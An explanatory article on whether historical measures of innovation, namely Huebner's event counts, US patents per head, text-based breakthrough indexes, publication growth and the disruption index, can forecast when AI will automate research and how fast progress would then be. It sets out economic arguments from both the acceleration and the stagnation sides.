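# Can historical rates of innovation forecast the automation of research by AI?

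## What is being forecast, and three ways to use the past

The innovation rate is the number of new inventions, discoveries or improvements that appear in a year, sometimes divided by population or by the amount of research behind them. Economists and historians estimate it from patents, lists of notable discoveries, scientific papers and economic growth. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use these records because AI systems now do part of the work of research. If invention followed a regular pattern in the past, that pattern might help predict when AI will take over the work of scientists and engineers, and how fast technology would advance afterward.

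Forecasters who start from this history reach opposite conclusions. Some see progress that has sped up over thousands of years and expect AI to speed it up again. Others see ideas that take more and more effort to find, and doubt that AI will do much more than offset the growing difficulty.

### The date and the pace

The automation of research means AI systems doing research tasks that people did before. The usual measure is the share of tasks that the systems finish without human help, and in AI research that share is rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours alone in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development (R&D) work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1%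 to 26% between March and August 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). One thing to forecast is the date when such shares will come close to 100%.

People often confuse whether AI can automate research with how much faster technology would then advance. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good as an example of this confusion and defines the two ideas separately. AI research reaches "R&D automatability" when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. "Self-sustaining acceleration" occurs when AI systems are enough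 to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Automatability can arrive without this acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or because a task that stays slow may hold up all the rest (a bottleneck). Automatability also does not guarantee automation, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing the research.

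Matt Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, in his newsletter New Things Under the Sun, lists research tasks that machines have already taken over, including typesetting, statistical calculation and searching through old journals. Overall growth stayed steady or slowed throughout. OpenAI expects that the overall pace of its research probably won't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the present pace of research.

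Forecasters in one pilot survey thought a threefold speed-up in AI progress was unlikely, even if AI could automate a good deal of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the survey, which asked how likely it is that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in only two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%.

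That survey measures future progress in units of a past rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy does the same, setting a threshold at AI that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Any error in measuring progress between 2018 and 2024 therefore carries over into the forecast.

The forecast also depends on the field of research. Most current figures concern AI research, which is largely digital and gives quick feedback, so a date for automating it would not also apply to medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the largest speed-ups in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

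### The basic measures

A patent is a legal right that protects an invention, usually for 20 years. A patent office examines each application and grants a patent if the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use, according to the German justice ministry's definition, reprinted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Erfindungen* (2026). Patents are easy to count but differ enormously in value.

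Economists who want to measure technology as a whole usually turn to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens finds a method that yields 3% more bread, its TFP has risen by 3%. TFP growth includes improvements that nobody patented, but also changes that are not inventions, such as workers moving from badly run firms to better ones.

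Research effort is the quantity of research input. It can be measured by counting researchers, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) instead divides research spending by the yearly earnings of highly educated workers. If a country spends $50 billion on research and such a worker earns $100,000, its effort is 500,000 "effective" researchers. Dividing by earnings avoids counting rising pay as rising effort.

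Research productivity is then the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Turned around, the definition becomes an identity, an equation that holds whatever the numbers are:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 1,000 researchers raise a country's technology by 2% a year. Research productivity is then 0.002 percentage points of growth per researcher. A generation later the country has 4,000 researchers and technology still grows by 2% a year, so research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, or 0.0005. Now let AI add the equivalent of 36,000 more researchers, for a total of 40,000. If research productivity stays at 0.0005, growth rises to 20% a year. If it falls to a fifth of that level because the easier ideas run out, growth is 4%. If it falls to a tenth, growth stays at 2% despite the added researchers.

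Forecasting with the identity therefore requires a further claim about how research productivity will change as effort rises, and most of the serious disagreement is about that claim.

Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements. If researchers add two bushels to a field's yield every year, the percentage gain shrinks each time, so by this measure their productivity is falling. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

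A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage each year, so it doubles at a fixed interval, about every 35 years at 2%. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. World output is the standard example. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses data in which the annual growth of world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If the percentage keeps rising in this way, the fitted curve can reach infinity at a finite date, which is called explosive growth.

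Cunningham and colleagues use "acceleration" to mean a rising growth rate. They distinguish it from steady exponential growth and from growth that fizzles out as the rate declines. People also describe exponential progress as accelerating, because the yearly additions get bigger. If growth rose once from 2% to 4% a year and then stayed at 4%, that would be a large historical event, but not self-sustaining acceleration.

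### Three inferences from history

The simplest way to use the past is to extend a trend in output. A forecaster fits a line or curve to a series such as patents, papers or economic growth and reads off values for later years. A variant is to look for a change in the trend's slope. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, did this for counts of discoveries in several fields in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It looked for a change around January 2026 and found a sharp one in software vulnerabilities, a weaker one in mathematics and none in algorithm optimisation.

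Extending a past trend gives a baseline for the pace question, which is the speed to expect if nothing important changes. It can't show how large a future change will be. Forecasting when AI will be able to do research requires a measure of what AI can do, which patent trends don't provide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 estimate that the length of research-like tasks that frontier systems can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations of recent trends in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

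Counts can also rise for reasons that have little to do with invention. Inventors and firms filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, 6% more than the year before, according to WAM's *Global patent applications hit record high in 2025* (2026). At that rate, applications would double in about 12 years. But according to IOL's *Milhões de pedidos de patentes num só ano* (2026), some patent offices reported many applications from individuals who had no professional help and had apparently used AI drafting tools. In the same article, the UN's intellectual property agency warns that these applications may reflect new ways of using the patent system rather than more investment in innovation.

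Another way to use the past is to estimate how output responded when research effort rose, and then treat AI systems as additional researchers. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 20 million people work in R&D today, perhaps a thousand times the research effort of two thousand years ago. The author credits that increase for the modern economy's faster growth, and suggests that AI far surpassing human experts might raise the world's research effort another hundredfold or more. In a similar argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI labour rivals human labour, the combined total should grow at roughly the AI rate, which they think would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years.

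This reasoning forecasts the pace of progress once AI can stand in for researchers, not when AI will reach that point. A numerical forecast requires a formula that relates growth to research effort and the existing level of technology, which economists call an idea production function. Two extrapolations in the argument are questionable. First, the historical effort came from people, who between them could do every part of the job, and adding AI that can do only some parts is different from adding more people. Second, the thousandfold rise took two millennia, whereas the forecast concerns a hundredfold rise in perhaps a few years, which is far faster than anything in the data.

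The last inference starts from a base rate, using how often events of a given kind happened in the past as a first estimate for a new case. Planned Obsolescence quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that any one new technology will raise growth by even one percentage point a year. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives examples consistent with his view. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. The steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and 0.38% a year for the next 20.

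Base rates can help estimate both the date and the pace: the date from how long earlier technologies took to arrive or how often ambitious research programmes succeeded, and the pace from the growth that followed. The difficulty is choosing which past events to use. Planned Obsolescence accepts Caplan's rule for ordinary technologies and for AI of the GPT-4 generation, but argues that AI able to do research should be compared with past expansions of the research workforce, which did raise growth. More data on technologies like the steam engine will not settle this, since no earlier technology did the whole job of a researcher. Inference Magazine also departs from its own historical cases, as it expects AI to add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, far more than steam ever did.

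### Why both sides think the record supports them

People who expect acceleration look at long-run growth. Davidson attributes the rise in growth over 10,000 years to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate. AI could restore the loop, because extra output can pay for more AI systems that do research, even though it no longer leads people to have more children.

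Those who expect slow progress see stagnation as the natural forecast from the last 150 years. Over that period, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year, and the computer and the internet did not raise that rate. Meanwhile the number of researchers rose enormously, so research productivity must have fallen. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it has fallen by a factor of 41 in the United States since the 1930s. World population growth is also slowing, and the supply of new researchers is probably slowing with it.

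The two camps disagree less about the facts than it might seem. Davidson accepts that research productivity is falling and considers both stagnation and growth above 30% a year plausible. If ideas get harder to find and only people look for them, growth slows as the population levels off. If AI does the research, growth depends on whether AI research effort can increase faster than ideas get harder to find. Neither 10,000 years of world output nor 150 years of American growth includes a case of AI doing the research. Davidson relies on the recent record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and gives the longer record more weight as the horizon lengthens.

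Even the evidence of a slowdown depends on what one counts as output. Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues followed the patenting of all US firms over 45 years. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), reports that patents per unit of research input have risen, while firms' growth has declined after allowing for their growth in patents. This can be true alongside the result of Bloom and colleagues, which concerns economic growth rather than patents, but the two lead to different forecasts. If ideas have become scarce, a large new supply of AI researchers would face the same scarcity. If ideas are still plentiful but their effect on growth has weakened, AI could multiply inventions while the economy speeds up much less. The rise in patents favours the second reading only if a patent today represents about as much invention as one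 did four decades ago.

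## Counting patents and listed inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory, used a list of famous discoveries and a count of patents to forecast that technological progress would dwindle. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and that the world was approaching an economic limit of technology. He meant the point at which the projects that remain possible, such as digging a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, are not worth doing. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

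### The event list and the fitted curve

Huebner took his list of discoveries from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 important events. For the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, he calculated the number per year per billion people in the world. This rate was highest in the decade around 1845 and fell through most of the 20th century. The 20th century had more events than the 19th, but population grew faster than the number of events.

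He then compared two simple models. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, every invention helps people make more of them, so the rate per person should rise exponentially. If it has a limit, the rate should climb, peak about halfway to the limit and sink toward zero, which gives a bell curve. Growing population distorts the bell, and Huebner allowed for that with this formula:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

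Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. Fitting the formula to yearly data from 1453 to 2003 gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832.

The exponential part gives the curve its bell shape. It equals 1 in 1832 and shrinks on either side. The term P^k₂ makes the bell taller and narrower as population grows, on the theory that a larger population invents faster and runs out of inventions sooner. Doubling the population raises the height by about 24%. Because population kept growing after 1832, the fitted curve doesn't peak until 1873.

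The world population was roughly 1.4 billion in 1873, so P^k₂ is 1.11 and the height of the bell is 16.8. That year is only 41 years from the centre, so the exponential part is 0.965 and r is about 16 events per billion people. For 2024, with about 7.9 billion people, the height is 28.5, but the exponential part is only 0.10, so r is just under 3. Huebner pointed out that this is as low as the peak rate of the Dark Ages.

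Multiplying each rate by that year's population gives the number of events worldwide, which is about 23 in both years (16.2 × 1.4 for 1873 and 2.9 × 7.9 for 2024). According to Huebner's curve, the world therefore produces about as many important developments in 2024 as it did in 1873. The rate fell between those years only because the population grew.

In between, the curve rises to about 41 events a year around 1980 and then drops. But the data behind it stop in 2003, when the yearly total was still close to its maximum. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), a New Scientist article about the paper, gives the rate at that time as seven per billion people, or roughly 40 events a year. Most of the later fall to 23 comes from the curve's bell shape, not from data in the reference book.

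### Where the limit comes from

To find the limit, Huebner multiplied r by population and added up the result over all time, past and future. A bell curve has a finite area, so he would have found a limit in any data to which he fitted one. If about 7,200 events make up 85% of the total, the limit is about 8,500 events, which leaves about 1,300 for the rest of history. Nobody can check directly whether the world passed 90% of the limit in 2018, because the limit comes only from the fitted curve.

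For comparison, Huebner fitted unlimited exponential growth to the same curve up to 1873 and extended it. The exponential curve grows by 0.7% a year, so technology doubles about once a century. On a scale where the limit is 100, it reaches about 90 in 2004 and the limited curve reaches 85, a gap of only five points after five and a half centuries. By 2038 the exponential curve reaches 114 and the limited curve 95, but in 2005 there were no later data to show which model was right.

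The formula also fits poorly with the idea that technology itself limits inventions to a fixed stock, since such a limit would not depend on how many people were looking. If population stays constant, the area under r is the same whatever its size, so the total number of events is proportional to population, at about 6,400 per billion people. A planet of two billion would eventually find twice as many inventions as a planet of one billion.

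Huebner considered dividing by population a cautious choice. Income per person grew 9.6-fold during the 20th century and population only 3.8-fold, so dividing by income would have produced a steeper decline. But any denominator that grows fast enough will turn a rising count into a falling rate. Events per person are a reasonable measure of how inventive the average person is, but forecasting how fast technology will advance requires the total number of events. The gap between the two measures would grow if AI did research, since AI systems would add to the events without adding to the population.

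### Patents per head since 1916

Huebner's second series is the number of US patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population. It peaked in 1916. He noticed an upswing in the 1990s but thought the series looked more like a bell curve than exponential growth. Unlike the event list, this series is easy to update.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has patent counts going back to 1790. Its *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) reports that it granted 43,892 utility patents, which cover inventions rather than designs or plants, in 1916. Foreign residents received 3,767 patents of all kinds that year. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves about 40,100 for US residents, or 393 per million people. FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a table in the Federal Reserve's economic database, gives USPTO's counts for 1992 to 2020 by where the first-named inventor lived.

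For later years, the available count is by owner instead of inventor. US owners received 179,000 utility patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, according to *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, a report from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. In 2019 the count by owner was about 7% higher than the count by inventor. If this percentage gap stayed the same, US inventors received about 142,000 patents in 2024.

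| Year | Utility patents to US inventors | Per million people | Compared with 1916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 40,100 | 393 | 100% |
| 1985 | 37,900 | 159 | 40% |
| 1999 | 83,900 | 301 | 77% |
| 2009 | 82,400 | 268 | 68% |
| 2013 | 133,600 | 423 | 108% |
| 2019 | 167,100 | 509 | 130% |
| 2024 | about 142,000 | 417 | 106% |

The rate passed its 1916 peak in 2013, was 30% above it in 2019 and has since fallen most of the way back to it. It probably changed little in 2025, when the patent office issued about 325,800 utility patents to applicants from all countries, almost the same number as the year before (Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*). A bell curve that peaked in 1916 should have kept falling, so the patent series no longer supports Huebner's forecast. It doesn't support exponential growth either, because even at its highest the rate had risen by less than a third in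 a century.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, had made this objection at the time. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports his claim that newer data already put patents per head at 95% of the old peak. Smart was right about the direction, but the official counts for US inventors give only about 77% for 2003, so he must have used a different count or been too optimistic.

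### The replies to Huebner

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to keep accelerating, told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary and so the results meant nothing. But according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 study by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which Murray had compiled for other purposes. Such close agreement with independent figures is evidence that the list was not arbitrary.

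Lists compiled by independent editors can still share the same biases. A reference book has limited pages, so its number of entries per year cannot grow exponentially even if invention does. Editors working in 2004 also knew which discoveries of 1870 had turned out to matter, but could only guess about those of 1995. Other editorial choices inflate the recent counts. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner argued that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

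Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested measuring capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. Only some of these have followed exponential trends. Direct measurement avoids relying on the editors' judgement, but a forecaster has to decide which capabilities to follow and has no obvious way to combine them into a single rate.

Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed a growing share of progress. He said that much of the innovation in a modern car takes place in automated design and computation that nobody lists as an invention. Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether innovations come from people or machines, and that anything historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor. His answer is reasonable for a single improvement but weaker for thousands of small ones, which can add up to a large gain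 even if no book lists any of them.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, agreed with Huebner that exponential change can't last but placed the peak in the present, with as much change still to come as had already happened. The abstract of Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes the decline as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. On that reading, the share fell partly because population grew fastest where few people had the means to invent. Huebner gave this problem as a reason to look at American patents as well.

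Huebner's second explanation for his curve is that the limit might lie in the human brain, which now receives far more information than it can process. In that case, he wrote, AI might raise the rate of innovation again, as might tools for filtering information and improvements to the brain. His data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and AI could reverse the decline only if the limit lies in the brain. So even someone who accepts the curve can't use it to predict what happens once AI does the research.

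### What patent counts miss

The recovery of patents per head is weak evidence of a recovery in invention, because the number of grants depends heavily on the patent office. Between 1946 and 1950, annual applications for utility patents fell by 17%, from 81,056 to 67,264, while the number the USPTO granted nearly doubled, from 21,805 to 43,039. Patents to US inventors also rose by 31% from 2009 to 2010, much more than inventiveness could plausibly have risen in a year.

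Staffing and backlogs also affect the count. *2024 Trends & Insights*, an analysis by the patent data company IFI Claims, reports that the office's backlog grew from 540,000 applications in 2018 to 750,000 about five years later. The office responded by hiring nearly 1,000 examiners in a year. Clearing such a backlog would raise the number of patents without any new inventions. Patents also lag behind inventions. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives the average delay before a US grant as 29.5 months in 2024, so an invention that enters the system in December 2026 would typically become a patent in the first half of 2029.

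Companies decide what to patent for business reasons. They may patent a minor advance to block competitors and keep an important one secret. US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). A marketing manager at IFI Claims wondered whether research departments were relying more on trade secrets or whether the drop was an after-effect of COVID (Briefly's *IFI Report*). The count alone doesn't show whether either explanation is right, and neither would mean that firms invented less in 2025.

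The choice of patent office can reverse a comparison between countries. NCSES counts patent families, each of which groups the patents on one invention in different countries. By its count, inventors in China received 82,708 of the 109,682 new AI patent families worldwide in 2024, while American inventors received 7,584. At the USPTO, American inventors received 11,994 AI patents and Chinese inventors received 1,998.

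Patents differ in value, so economists usually count how often later patents cite each one, but this correction has large gaps. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A patent for a method of swinging on a swing, issued in 2002 to a five-year-old, had eleven. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) gives both examples and explains that the USPTO has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Many of the swing patent's citations came from examiners, and several of the patents citing it concern proteins that bind to DNA.

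All these problems also affect the finding of Fort and colleagues that patents per unit of research input have risen.

### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Kelly and colleagues wanted a measure of a patent's importance that would work for 1850 as well as for 2000, so they based it on the patents' wording. They collected the full text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They defined an important patent as one that differs from the patents before it and resembles those after it.

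The first step is to give each word a weight. Common words such as "process" reveal little about an invention, so text analysts usually give more weight to words that appear in few documents. The ordinary version of this method would fail for the most influential patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", and so many later patents used it that the phrase now looks common. Kelly and colleagues therefore count only earlier patents:

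weight of a word = (its share of the words in the patent) × log[earlier patents / (1 + earlier patents containing the word)]

Suppose there are 380,000 earlier patents. The logarithm is about 10.5 for a phrase that appears in nine of them and 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them.

The weights turn each patent into a list of numbers, one for each word. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score from 0, for patents with no words in common, to 1, for patents that use the same words in the same proportions. Both patents in a pair use the logarithm as of the earlier patent's date, so a 1990 patent that mentions alternating current still counts as close to Tesla's. Most pairs have little in common, with a median score of 0.078.

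Next, Kelly and colleagues add up a patent's similarity to all patents filed in the five years before it (backward similarity) and in the ten years after it (forward similarity). Importance is the ratio of the two:

importance = forward similarity / backward similarity

A patent with a forward similarity of 150 and a backward similarity of 50 scores 3. A routine patent in a busy field might have 150 in both directions and score 1. Kelly and colleagues then subtract from each score the average for patents issued that year, because changes in language and in the number of patents shift all the scores. They call the top 10% of patents over the whole period "breakthroughs", and their index is the number granted each year divided by the US population.

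A test of the measure used about 250 patents that published lists describe as historic. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by the text measure and above 54% by citations. Comparing each patent with the average for its year nearly closed the gap, to 78% against 75%. The text measure is therefore most useful for comparing different eras, where citations do worst. It also makes some large mistakes, such as placing pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

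The index shows three waves of breakthroughs. The first, from 1870 to 1880, includes the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, consists largely of plastics and other chemicals. The third, from 1985 to the end of the data, includes computing, genetics and telecommunications. Huebner's fitted peak of 1873 falls in the first wave, but his patent peak of 1916 falls between the first and second. The simple count of patents per head, by contrast, was nearly flat from 1870 to 1930, then lower until it rose sharply after 1980.

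A single bell curve can't describe the three waves in the index, but the index is less reliable as evidence that the third wave was larger than the others. Subtracting each year's average removes any change that affects all patents equally, including a real rise or fall in their quality. If a constant 10% of patents met the index's threshold each year, the index would equal a tenth of patents per head, so a surge in patenting would raise it even if the patents were no better. Kelly and colleagues add that when patenting increases in a field such as software, the field's early patents can look influential only because many similar ones follow.

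Their measure also requires ten years of later patents, so a patent filed in 2026 gets its full score only in 2036. A version that uses a single year of later patents is available sooner and does help predict which patents others will cite. The disruption index, which applies a related idea to citations, has the same delay. AI drafting tools could cause another problem. Subtracting yearly averages works if changes in language affect all patents about equally, but they wouldn't if software wrote some applications and not others.

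### Inventions made with AI

Even if patents measured invention well, they would not show how much of it AI had done, because the law requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only natural persons can be inventors. The current rules for examiners, USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treat AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. Examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

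The legal test is conception, which means a person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, specific enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough, so asking an AI system for a better battery does not qualify. Someone who works out a particular battery chemistry and uses AI to check the calculations has conceived an invention.

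The difficult cases lie between these, such as when an engineer asks an AI for a design, receives a finished one and sees that it will work. The guidance says that AI may "generate ideas" and remain a tool of the person who conceived the invention, but it doesn't explain whether recognising a good answer counts as conceiving it. It is clearer about new plant varieties, where the inventor must have helped create the plant as well as recognised that it is unique.

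In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance that applied a test for joint inventors to people who worked with AI. The test asks, among other things, whether a person made a significant contribution to the invention. The USPTO withdrew the guidance in November 2025 and now uses the test only to decide whether two or more people are joint inventors, since an AI system can't be one.

Patent records can therefore omit an AI contribution in several ways. When a person conceives an invention with help from AI, the patent names only the person. If the AI system conceived it but the application names a person, the patent looks the same, because the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the true ones. If the applicants decide that nobody meets the test, they may not apply, and the invention never enters the patent data. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system,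 the US version must still list only the person, and the USPTO won't accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names AI alone.

Lawyers' advice leaves even less information in the public record. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), says the guidance reinforces the need to document what people contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. Companies that follow this advice may keep detailed internal records of who did what, but researchers studying the published patents won't see them.

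The term "AI patents" refers to patents on AI technology, not to inventions made by AI. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports that patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. This growth shows where companies expect to make money, but not whether people or AI systems made the inventions.

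## Counting scientific papers and measuring how new they are

Scientific papers provide a record of research going back to the 17th century that doesn't depend on patent offices or on what companies choose to protect. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pioneered the study of its growth. According to Pendlebury in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price observed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the number of journals had tended to double every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century.

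Price knew that such growth couldn't last forever. He expected an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing as science ran short of money and talented people. Scholars widely accepted this forecast, but Baker and Powell (2024) point out in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* that the slowdown didn't come. As with Huebner's bell curve, early data can't show where the limit of an S-curve lies.

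Later estimates of the growth rate vary with the method. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases in *Growth rates of modern science* and found that the total number of publications had grown by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. A five-segment curve fitted the data best, and the changes in growth correspond to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, also called *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), counted the older works that recent papers cite. In one of its fits, the number of these works grows by 0.3% a year until about 1750, by 3.1% until the late 1920s, and by 9.4% until 2002, doubling every 7.8 years in this last period. After 2002 the same fit falls by 26% a year, almost certainly because the newest papers had not had time to collect citations. Over 50 years, the literature grows 7-fold if it doubles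 every 17.3 years and 85-fold if it doubles every 7.8 years.

Neither figure measures how fast discoveries grew. *How AI could slow scientific progress* reports that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but argues that progress was constant or slowing by every available measure. A scientist can split one result among several papers, repeat a known result or publish a mistake, and each paper adds one to the count. It is also unclear what counts as a paper. Microsoft Academic, one of the four databases that Bornmann and colleagues used, held 212 million items in 2019 and gave no document type for 77 million of them.

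### The disruption index

Researchers often measure how new papers are with the disruption index, also called the CD index. It is based on the assumption that when a paper breaks with earlier work, later authors cite the paper and stop citing that work.

A network of six papers is enough to show the calculation. An old paper describes a method. Paper X cites the old paper and proposes something different. Four more papers appear in the next five years:

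- Papers 1 and 2 cite X but not the old paper.
- Paper 3 cites both.
- Paper 4 cites the old paper but not X.

The score for X is:

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite X and none of its references, B is the number that cite X and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not X. Here F is 2, B is 1 and R is 1, so the score is (2 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. The score ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both X and at least one of its references, to 1, when every later paper cites X and none of its references.

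The score can change even if X stays the same. Suppose paper 1 had a longer reference list that included the old paper. F would fall to 1, B would rise to 2 and the score would drop from 0.25 to −0.25. If instead five more papers cited only the old paper, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.11.

An important paper can have a low score. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure led to a Nobel Prize, but it scores −0.22 because it built on existing theorems that people kept citing. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores 0.62 because it replaced earlier models.

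A high score also doesn't reliably identify a breakthrough. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) uses data from a recent study in *Science* to rank countries by the share of their papers that score above zero. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China was 66th with 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may detect authors who replace internationally known references with local ones.

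Tests against expert opinion have had mixed results. Some found that Nobel-winning papers score highly, and others found that landmark papers score no higher than ordinary ones. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to survey roughly 18,000 immunologists, asking them to name revolutionary papers in their field, and then compare their answers with the scores.

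### The decline and the missing references

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) made the best-known use of the index in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations in the five years after publication. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 for social science papers and from 0.36 to 0 for physical science papers. For patents on drugs and medicine, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Most of the decline came early in each period.

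Park and colleagues found similar trends in the wording of titles. The number of different words divided by the total number of words fell by 76% to 88%, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common, while verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tends to fall as the number of titles grows and common words are repeated.

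The main objection is that some papers appear in the database without any references, which raises their scores. If the database is missing X's only reference, papers 1, 2 and 3 all seem to cite X alone and paper 4 drops out of the calculation. X's score becomes 3/3, or 1, the highest possible. Suppose 30% of the papers from an early year have this problem and the rest average 0.03. The average for that year is then 0.32. If better record-keeping later cuts the share to 2%, the average falls to 0.05 without any change in the science.

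Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this is mostly what happened. A bug in the plotting software had omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents, all with a score of exactly 1, from the published histograms, though they were still included in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

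In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that the sample of 100 papers came from a different and worse database. The database they used contains 48 of those papers and properly records the references for 45 of them. The critics' database also includes millions of editorials and obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, none of which would normally cite anything.

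The two groups also disagree about a test with randomized citations. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations between papers while keeping the number each paper made and received, and the average score still fell in much the same way. Park and colleagues say this is expected because the shuffling effectively preserves R. When R is left out of the formula, the real scores still decline but the shuffled ones stay flat.

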